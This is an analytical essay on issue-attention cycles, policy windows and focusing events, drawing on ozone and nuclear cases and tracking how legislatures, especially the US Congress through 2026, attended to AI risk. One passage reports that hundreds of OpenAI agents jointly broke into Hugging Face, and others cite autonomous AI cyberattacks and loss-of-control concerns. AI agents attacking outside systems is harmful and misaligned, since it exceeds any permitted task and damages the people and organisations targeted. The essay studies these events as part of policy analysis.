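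Peters and Hogwood used the official manual of the US government to list 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They called the creation of a new organisation an *initiation*, the replacement of one by another with a similar purpose a *succession*, and abolition without replacement a *termination*. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The peak decade accounted for 67% of all changes in environmental policy and 61% in defence, but only 29% in natural resources.

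They compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked in the next decade, and it came first only in social welfare. If the two peaks had been unrelated and spread evenly over the five decades, only two or three of the twelve would have matched. The link was looser for new organisations, which are the closest thing in the data to a first response. They peaked in the same decade as public concern in five areas, later in four and earlier in three. Peters and Hogwood treat these results as tentative because decades are a coarse measure. For example, an agency founded in 1961 and a panic in 1969 would count as simultaneous.

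Peters and Hogwood also found that successions rose after the surge, from 38% of all changes in commerce in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, as officials reworked the agencies of the New Deal. One reason they give is that governments make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and then have to find a better arrangement. This is limited evidence against the idea that first responses stay as they are, since a government can reorganise an agency without changing its policy, or change the policy and keep the agency.

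The evidence for Downs's claim that activity settles at a higher level after the peak is weaker than it appears. Peters and Hogwood report that activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. But their "1930s" cover less than seven years and their "1970s" cover twelve and a half. Transport had about 2.2 changes per year before its peak decade and about 1.8 per year afterwards. The yearly rate still rose in defence, international affairs and welfare.

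The Canadian political scientist Michael Howlett tested the cycle outside the United States in 1997. He tracked nuclear energy and acid rain on the public and government agendas from 1977 to 1992, and found little support for either Downs's cycle or punctuated equilibrium. A comment in the same journal two years later objected to his data, his statistics and his reading of the theories. A study of two issues over sixteen years could not refute Downs's claim about most domestic problems, but the result is a reason not to assume that the pattern he saw in America holds elsewhere.

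### Competition, enthusiasm and criticism

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk doubted that social problems have stages. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), they described problems as competing for attention in public arenas, such as newspapers, courts, legislative committees and charitable foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, measured in column inches, hearing days or staff time, for example. Drama, novelty and a good fit with the interests of powerful groups help a problem win a place, while repetition hurts it because audiences become saturated. The arenas also influence each other, so a court case may lead to news stories and then a hearing. A problem can grow in one arena while it shrinks in another.

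The two accounts disagree about why attention falls. Downs argues that people mostly turn away because they have learned how much they would have to sacrifice for a solution, although he adds that a newer issue usually helps draw them away. Hilgartner and Bosk argue that a problem can lose its place even when solving it would take little sacrifice, because something more dramatic has come along or because everyone has heard it before. If Downs is right, it would help for a public warning to offer an easy first step. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, repeating the same warning every year will become less and less effective.

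Baumgartner and Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that surges of attention come in two kinds. In a wave of enthusiasm, people are excited about what something new will do, and the government creates agencies to promote it. Supporters staff these agencies, and most other people leave them alone. In a wave of criticism, opponents draw in people and institutions that had not been involved, which tends to weaken or break up the existing arrangements.

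American nuclear power went through both. After the Second World War, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint House-Senate committee to oversee it. The commission came to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. From the late 1960s, critics took their case to other committees, the courts and the states. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

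An early warning about AI is a criticism, but it may reach legislators during a wave of enthusiasm. The institution they then create could be responsible for both promoting and restraining AI. The name of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation covers both purposes. Baumgartner and Jones's history suggests that critics can dismantle such an arrangement, but in the case of nuclear power that took nearly thirty years.

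### Streams, windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, another political scientist, asked why governments act on a problem at one time and not at another. He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s, and set out his answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently of each other:

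- The *problem stream* consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, through statistics, disasters or complaints about existing programmes.
- The *policy stream* consists of proposals that specialists draft, criticise and revise, often long before anybody in power wants them.
- The *politics stream* consists of elections, changes of personnel, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

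A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes it possible to join those two with the policy stream. Kingdon wrote that windows "do not stay open long". Joining the streams takes *policy entrepreneurs*, his term for people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and attach it to a problem when they get the chance.

An alert on its own adds only to the problem stream, so legislators will have nothing to adopt when the policy window opens unless someone has already drafted a measure.

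Windows are not necessarily the work of disasters. Kingdon thought that many open on a schedule, for instance when a law comes up for renewal. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested this by counting monthly mentions of six issues in Canada's Parliament from 1977 to 1992. The issues were acid rain, nuclear power, capital punishment, drugs, the constitution and Native affairs. He distinguished four types of window:

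| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Scheduled events, such as budgets, elections and the speech that opens a session | Some effect on all six issues, with mentions bunching around elections |
| Spillover | A related issue that is already on the agenda | A strong link between Native affairs and the constitution (a correlation of 0.52), and a weak one between acid rain and nuclear power (0.10) |
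| Discretionary | A politician's choice to raise a matter of public concern | Infrequent: news coverage clearly led Parliament only on capital punishment, by two months |
| Random | A crisis or accident | No evidence |

The last row is weaker than it looks. Howlett looked for randomness across each whole series and found regular cycles instead, many lasting about four, six or twelve months. Parliament's calendar of sittings and breaks might produce such cycles. A series could also contain a sharp jump after a single accident without looking random overall. The finding about routine windows is more useful, although many of the correlations behind it are small. Advocates can prepare for a budget or an election because they know roughly when it will happen. Spillover may matter for AI too, as the Nvidia hearings of December 2026 suggest.

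In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time as the public. People usually identify focusing events afterwards, by the attention they got, which makes it trivially true that focusing events get attention. Birkland avoided this problem by studying whole classes of disaster, including forgotten ones.

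He found that the effect of a disaster depended on who was already working on the problem. Seismologists and engineers had long worked on reducing earthquake damage, and hearings after earthquakes covered their ideas. No comparable group worked on hurricanes, and hearings after them dealt mostly with relief for the victims. Oil spills fit the same pattern. Congress had argued about liability for spills for some fifteen years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

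### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would mean more skin cancer. This was an early public warning in the strict sense, since it rested on theory and nobody had yet observed any loss.

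Governments acted on the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) within a few years. Congress held hearings the year it was published, and in 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act so that the Environmental Protection Agency could restrict substances that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The ban was cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps.

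The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation, and scientists lowered their estimates of the eventual loss of ozone. World production of CFCs had dropped after the action on spray cans, but it began to rise again because of other uses. An observer in 1983 might reasonably have concluded that the warning had passed through Downs's cycle and produced only a restriction on spray cans.

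Concern about the ozone layer in the 1970s also left behind an international committee and a US law. The United Nations Environment Programme had set up the committee of experts in 1977, and it began negotiations on a treaty in 1982. In the United States, environmental lawyers sued the EPA under the 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act and won a timetable for a decision on CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts that would halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it repeatedly, and the world has now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances from 1990 levels.

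The ozone hole made the danger visible, and the order of events suggests that it contributed to this, though how much is unclear. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks had rested on older models of global ozone loss. The politics had also shifted for other reasons. The chemical company DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes, and Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty within an administration that generally disliked regulation.

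The 1974 warning was decisive for the ban on spray cans, because no disaster had happened that could explain the ban. Its effect on the treaty came later, through a statute, a committee of experts, a draft convention and some research on substitutes, which all survived the lull without needing much public interest. The ban did not get in the way of the treaty, although people who had given up spray cans may have thought for a while that the problem was solved.

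Ozone was an easy case by Downs's standards. A few companies made the gases, substitutes could be developed, and consumers hardly noticed the difference, so the stage of realising the cost was mild. Few people expect restrictions on advanced AI to cause as little disruption.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling malfunction, a stuck valve and mistakes by its operators. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

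In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island. The engineer's warning was specific and correct, and acting on it would have taken very little effort. But it was made inside a company, so it is weak evidence of how legislators treat warnings.

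After the accident, a commission appointed by President Carter prompted reforms of operator training, emergency planning and control-room design. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. Regulators approved no new reactors until 2012, but the accident was only partly responsible, since utilities had already nearly stopped ordering them. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but no treaty followed.

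The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was far worse, spreading fallout across much of Europe and forcing the Soviet Union to evacuate about 116,000 people that year. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet government had acknowledged the accident. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance.

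They could move so quickly because much of the work was already done. In the seven years since Three Mile Island, experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had drawn on its lessons to write voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Few people outside the field had heard of these guidelines, but negotiators turned them into treaty text. Both sides in the Cold War were prepared to deal with the agency's technical staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Plant operators later formed a world association modelled on the American inspection institute.

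Earlier warnings about Chernobyl's reactor design did not prevent the accident there. In 1983, specialists starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The designers knew about this and intended to make changes, but had not made them when the same effect contributed to the Chernobyl explosion.

The usual explanation for the contrast between the two accidents is that Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders. That is plausible, but the accidents also differed in severity, secrecy and how far preparations had advanced, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these factors. The two conventions agreed so quickly in 1986 were also limited in scope. They require governments to share information and cooperate in providing help, but they do not make any reactor safer. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants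 took until 1994.

### Whether a crisis needs a plan already in place

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry between the US and China and weak international institutions make binding agreements on AI close to impossible for now, and that a crisis may be the only thing that changes this. They want governments to prepare for one. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

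They therefore recommend that governments draft agreements in advance, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt them quickly. Governments should also give AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, invest in ways to shut models down, and keep private channels open between rival states. Companies should share more of what they know with governments, since they hold most of the data on how their systems fail.

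A stronger version of the claim is that a crisis produces good policy *only* where proposals and institutions already exist. The cases that people usually cite support it less well than one might expect:

| Event | What already existed | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The IAEA, with voluntary safety standards | Voluntary inspections and guidelines |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | A framework convention, an expert committee, possible substitutes | Binding cuts in CFCs within about two and a half years |
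| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA, with guidelines close to treaty text | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | The World Health Organization, with binding health regulations | Revised regulations in 2024 and a treaty in 2025 without enforcement powers or American participation |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The IAEA, with several treaties in force | A non-binding action plan |

Preparation is clearly not sufficient for a strong international response. The Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the institutions were far better developed, but the international response was weaker. Nor was preparation sufficient for Covid-19, although a specialised agency already existed and the harm was vastly greater than in any of the other cases. Governments also have to want the same thing, and it helps if they agree on what happened. After Chernobyl, Swedish instruments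 pointed to a Soviet reactor within days, whereas governments still dispute the origin of Covid-19. The cause of an AI disaster might be similarly disputed, because it could be hard to tell whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it.

These cases also do not show that preparation is necessary. All five events happened in fields that already had some relevant institution, so none shows what happens without one. Writers chose them because they are famous and well documented, not at random from all crises, so they cannot show how often prepared or unprepared governments respond well. A crisis for which nobody had a plan, and which led to nothing, would rarely be cited as a precedent. Hindsight adds a further bias, because specialists produce proposals on almost every subject. A historian who studies a successful policy will nearly always find an earlier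 draft of it, and may overlook the many drafts that went nowhere.

Agreements do not always need a crisis. Governments concluded the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before any disaster in either place, and several restricted spray cans eleven years before the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989.

The evidence supports the view that preparation makes a response faster and influences its content. Nobody could have negotiated the 1986 conventions from nothing in five months. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes supports the same conclusion, and is stronger evidence because he did not include only famous disasters.

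But preparation does not guarantee good policy. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs often start with a favourite solution and look for a problem to attach it to, so a legislature may respond to a disaster with a measure that was ready but does not fit the problem. Companies and security agencies can prepare drafts as easily as safety researchers can, so after an AI disaster legislators could pass a bill that the people who spent years warning of the disaster did not write. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and they warn that the unprepared will have policy imposed on them.

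## How much attention legislatures have given AI, 2016 to 2026

Knowing how much legislators talk about AI helps in judging whether they forget warnings about it. Researchers have measured this by counting mentions, bills, laws and speeches. Nearly all of these counts cover AI in general, including research grants and school curricula, so they overstate how much attention legislators have paid to catastrophic risk.

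### Mentions, bills and laws

The longest series comes from the annual AI Index, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The *2021 AI Index Report* found that AI came up more than three times as often in the record of the 2019–2020 Congress as in that of the previous Congress. This growth came well before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so neither can have caused it.

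The number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* notes that few of them passed. Across 75 countries, Stanford HAI counted 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. Ninefold growth over eight years averages about 32% a year, so growth in 2024 was below that average. The 2024 total is also small, at about 25 mentions per country.

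American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, counts only 99 in 2024 and 144 in 2025, while the number of bills nearly doubled, from 634 to 1,208. Transformer reported 1,346 bills partway through 2026. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts more than 100 new laws by 1 July, when most states had finished their sessions.

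The counts of 131 and 99 laws for 2024 differ because the trackers define an AI law differently. Comparing Stanford's figure for 2024 with MultiState's for 2025 would suggest that state lawmaking grew by 10%, whereas MultiState's own figures show growth of 45%. A narrower definition can also show much faster growth. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted only bills aimed at the private sector, found 86 for 2023 and 589 for 2025.

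Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that legislative activity was still growing at every level, but US federal policy had shifted toward deregulation. Politicians can give AI a lot of attention because they want fewer rules for it.

### AI's share of debate in 33 parliaments

As with hearings, shares are a better measure than counts. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) measures AI's share of 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample isn't random, because it includes only countries where individual speeches could be recovered from official records, but it is varied, with countries such as Kenya, India, Germany and the United States.

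A search of the speeches in each language for terms related to AI, automation and similar technologies found 19,411 speeches. A language model then classified 5,317 of them as connecting AI to work, for example by discussing jobs, wages, skills or monitoring by employers. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a test set of 538 speeches, and with another coder on 85.8% of a deliberately difficult set of 190.

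Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of these that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all speeches that dealt with AI and work, which tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57%. The share that dealt with all other aspects of AI combined grew by about 30%, from 0.87% to 1.13%. Work therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the increase. Most warnings about loss of control would fall in the slower-growing group, but Chueri and Törnberg did not count them separately.

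The 1.70% may somewhat overstate interest in AI, because the first search was deliberately broad and would include speeches that mentioned automation only in passing. The rise is more reliable than the level, as long as the search made the same kinds of errors every year. The data cover only floor debates in one chamber per country, not committee hearings, and end before the events of summer 2026.

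Much of this debate is about how to use AI more. Of the responses proposed in speeches on AI and work, 55.2% involved investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation for people who lose out. Among speeches that took a clear view, about 90% of those from radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work, while 80% to 86% of those from parties of the right described it as an opportunity. Governing parties were more favourable than opposition parties. Most of this attention is what Baumgartner and Jones call a wave of enthusiasm, so a warning that gets AI onto the agenda may give more floor time to people who want to speed up its adoption.

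### Who shaped the early debate in Washington

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether the public influenced Congress on AI. Schiff collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keywords to identify those that discussed innovation, competition with other countries, or ethics, including safety, bias and human rights. He then tested whether one group's attention in a given week predicted another's.

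When public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages that week, or 22.4% above their usual level. A similar rise in congressional messages predicted only 2.4% more messages from the public, and a similar rise in *New York Times* coverage predicted 13.1% more from Congress. Public messages about innovation also predicted congressional ones, but the link for ethics was weaker and could have been due to chance. Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI.

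That conclusion may be too strong, because members of Congress sent only about two messages a week on ethics, and a real effect would be hard to detect in so few. Schiff also cautions that Congress and the public may both have been responding to the same events. But another of his findings supports the conclusion. Between 2017 and 2019, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, while its share of public messages rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. If legislators had been following the volume of public talk, their messages would hardly have changed so much. Specialists, advocacy groups or the press may have reached them more directly, although Schiff did not test this.

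By 2023, members of Congress were hearing warnings from the people who built the systems. Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators he feared that his industry could cause "significant harm to the world". The witnesses at the second were Dario Amodei and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

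The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach argues that senators did not consider stronger measures because they adopted three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead of China.

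Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list doesn't clearly support this. She labels eight of the seventeen witnesses at the first five hearings as industry alone. She labels two more, Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, as both industry and academia, and neither was there to defend the companies. Senators repeated what witnesses said, but that doesn't show that the witnesses persuaded them. Blumenthal may have thought a pause unlikely because he expected too few senators to vote for one.

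The hearings did not lead to a law, but Blumenthal kept working on the subject. In 2025 he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers to have advanced systems evaluated for loss of control before release. A senator who already knows the subject and has a bill drafted can keep raising a warning when other legislators are paying it little attention.

While the hearings were under way, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer also held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums". A quiet period may have followed. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says that Congress paid little attention to AI until 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because executives considered it too powerful.

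That is an exaggeration, at least for the House. In 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any government might lose control of its AI systems. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, records that one expert, Robert Atkinson, did not think AI would kill anyone in the room, though all the experts stressed how fast its capabilities were growing.

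### How many members discuss AGI

Advocates of stronger AI policy have claimed that by mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They say the number was only a handful in early 2023 and doubled roughly every 5.5 months.

These figures are inconsistent. Growth from five members to 40 is three doublings, which over about 40 months means one every thirteen months. If the number had doubled every 5.5 months throughout, it would have reached about 770, more than the 535 members of Congress. The faster rate could describe recent growth alone, but at that rate five members would grow to 40 in sixteen and a half months, so the number would have had to stay at about five until early 2025.

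*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. Its author used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to search for every member's public statements, and another language model to score them. The count therefore dates from September 2025 or later. The author calls the exercise subjective and noisy. Taking AGI seriously is a stricter test than mentioning it, so the two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

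Some of those 20 had not taken up the warning that AI might escape human control. Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, for instance, were concerned only about losing an AI race to China, and members like these see the prospect of AGI as a reason to build it faster.

Many more members have a position on AI in general. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* classified the 256 members for whom its reporter found enough material, and the results were "strikingly partisan". The LessWrong post found no comparable split on AGI, though one would be hard to see among only 20 members. If both are right, concern about advanced AI has so far not divided along party lines the way views on AI as a whole have.

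### The surge of 2026

Congress was already working on AI when the events usually credited with the surge took place. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft framework containing the main proposals on 4 June. About five weeks later, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, which may have added urgency. The House Science Committee approved its parts of the framework that month, and a separate bill on the most powerful systems, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July.

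Attention rose sharply in the second week of September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control, and the warning spread widely online. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a "flurry of proposals" on 9 September. Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator and backed "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen urged talks with China on safety. Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

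Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said on a television talk show that day, "This is scary stuff." He hoped to make progress on a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing, which would require developers to work with government experts on testing models for nuclear and biological dangers. OpenAI was among the first to offer a plan. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the AI policy window was "open, for now", a description Kingdon might have used, and that the company intended to use it.

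Within days, the heads of the AI companies were publicly debating how fast development should go. Amodei argued on 12 September that the industry had to pace its work, and Altman agreed. Many of the company heads said that governments could help supervise it, though the Associated Press said it was unclear how much oversight they would accept. On 16 September, House Democrats made their appeal to Speaker Johnson about the recess, with the support of 107 members. At the end of the month, company leaders signed the voluntary accord with the President.

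One adviser told the Journal that this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". Bengio and Russell had given the same message in open session three years earlier, though the adviser may be right about most politicians, since a subcommittee hearing reaches few of them. The message led to more hearings in 2023 and dozens of proposals in 2026.

In the meantime, AI systems had carried out real attacks, which LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links to the growing concern about loss of control. An election was two months away, and in an Associated Press poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. So much pressure had built up that a resignation letter may have been enough to set off a response. But members also had reason to copy one another once the subject was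 popular, and several announcements on one Wednesday look more like copying than independent responses to that pressure. The drafts that already existed in June are better evidence of work that earlier warnings might have influenced.

The warning also drew a partisan reply. Cruz and the White House AI adviser David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz questioned Coxon's motives in the same week that he described AI as frightening.

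When Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Those voters could include people worried about electricity bills as well as people worried about extinction. The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive then shifted much of the attention in November to chip exports. House leaders of both parties backed using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Such limits may slow a rival's AI development without making American systems any safer.

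### What became of the House package

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft covered cybersecurity, research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as safety rules, so a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up and sent each part to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee cleared its parts within weeks, but none of them had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", as Saxena reported.

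The FRONTIER Act, the part of the package closest to the warnings, went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce, and had not yet had a hearing in mid-September. It would make developers of the most capable models disclose details about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside verification. It would also override some state AI laws, which was the most contested provision in the draft. Obernolte and Trahan split the package, which let the less disputed parts move first, so the eleven bills that cleared committee are very weak evidence of how Congress was responding to warnings of catastrophe.

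Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a single bill that recombined the pieces. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues relayed a report that Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

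Three days later, the Associated Press reported that several AI bills and drafts were still circulating in Congress, with no consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a shutdown function. Members had not agreed on whether federal law should override state law. About a month of the session remained, and any bill the House passed would still need time in the Senate. Bills not passed by the end of the session would face new committee chairs in January.

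It was also unclear who would take up the subject in the new Congress. In September, Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had discussed a select committee on AI with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and he had not ruled one out by October. Some of the incoming chairs then lobbied against it. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

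A select committee might give Congress a regular place to handle AI, but it could also increase the number of people who must agree to a bill. Earlier congressional working groups on AI produced little beyond road maps and basic proposals. In November, instead of a select committee, members created an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to help draft bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly. A caucus cannot hold a markup or report a bill to the floor, but it can keep staff working on an issue after news coverage fades.

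### Cycle, punctuations or steady growth

The available counts all grew over the periods they cover, at very different rates:

| Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the US congressional record | 2017–18 to 2019–20 | more than 70% |
| Mentions in 75 national legislatures | 2016 to 2024 | about 32% |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 2022 to 2023 | 106% |
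| AI bills proposed in US states | 2024 to 2025 | 91% |
| AI's share of speeches in 33 parliaments | 2023 to early 2026 | about 19% |

The number of bills grew fastest, as the friction account would predict, since introducing a bill requires almost nobody else's agreement. But the growth rates cover different periods, and some compare only two years. Mentions and speeches across many countries show the trend best, and they look more like steady growth than a series of jumps. None of these measures shows the decline that Downs's cycle requires. However, averages over dozens of countries can hide jumps, because one parliament may lose interest in the same year that another becomes interested.

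Attention to catastrophic risk in the US seems to have changed less steadily. It rose in 2023 with the hearings and Senate forums, apparently eased off in 2025, and rose much higher in 2026. As in Downs's account, interest fell before legislators had solved the problem. But in Downs's cycle people lose interest after learning what a solution would cost, and Congress had never settled on a solution. A change of party control may explain the lull just as well. Democrats held the Senate majority during the "Oversight of AI" hearings and lost it in January 2025.

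The 2026 rise could be a punctuation, in which case attention should settle at a higher level, or the second stage of a Downs cycle, in which case it should later decline. Some of the rise may also be election-year activity, which concentrates attention to almost any issue in a short period. Hearings and floor speeches on loss of control in the second half of 2027 would be a better guide to whether the rise will last than those in the spring, when new committee chairs will be holding the investigations they promised voters.

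## Whether one issue crowds out another

The investigations that new committee chairs have promised for 2027 will use hearing days that other subjects might have had. One issue crowds out another if legislators would have paid more attention to the second had the first not risen on the agenda. Nobody can observe what legislators would have done, so researchers have to infer it.

When a new issue seems to crowd out an old one, legislators may already have tired of the old one and would have dropped it in a quiet month too. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) reject a sharp contrast between issue cycles and competition. They argue that a cycle describes how attention rises and falls, while competition among issues causes those changes. This account fits newspapers, which fill their front pages every day, but it fits legislatures less well because they can drop a subject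 without taking up another.

Legislators may also redefine an issue. A committee might hold a hearing on AI safety one year and one on AI and national security the next, with many of the same witnesses discussing much the same dangers. Anyone counting hearings by title would record that one subject had replaced another.

Shares of attention can also mislead, because they must sum to 100%. Chueri and Törnberg found that AI's share of speeches in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The combined share of all other topics therefore fell from 98.94% to 98.30%, so each lost about 0.65% of its share on average. At that rate, a topic with 10% of speeches would have dropped to about 9.94%. Even that small loss may not be real, because one speech can be about both AI and another topic.

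The loss could still be concentrated. If the entire gain had come from one topic with 5% of speeches, that topic would have lost an eighth of its share. Displacement would therefore show up in particular committees and weeks, when a hearing on one subject uses the room, staff and members' time that another could have had. The best evidence comes from issues that surged for reasons unrelated to the issues they might have displaced.

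### Zhu's zero-sum model

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 caused such a surge. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, used this period to test a *zero-sum* theory, in which an issue can gain public attention only at the expense of others. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, Zhu started from the premise that capacity is limited. For example, a network newscast had room for twelve to fifteen stories. Earlier studies had often examined one issue at a time without accounting for competing issues, and a preliminary test suggested that this overstated the effect of news coverage by 30% to 78%.

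Zhu's model describes how concern about an issue changes from one week to the next:

Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

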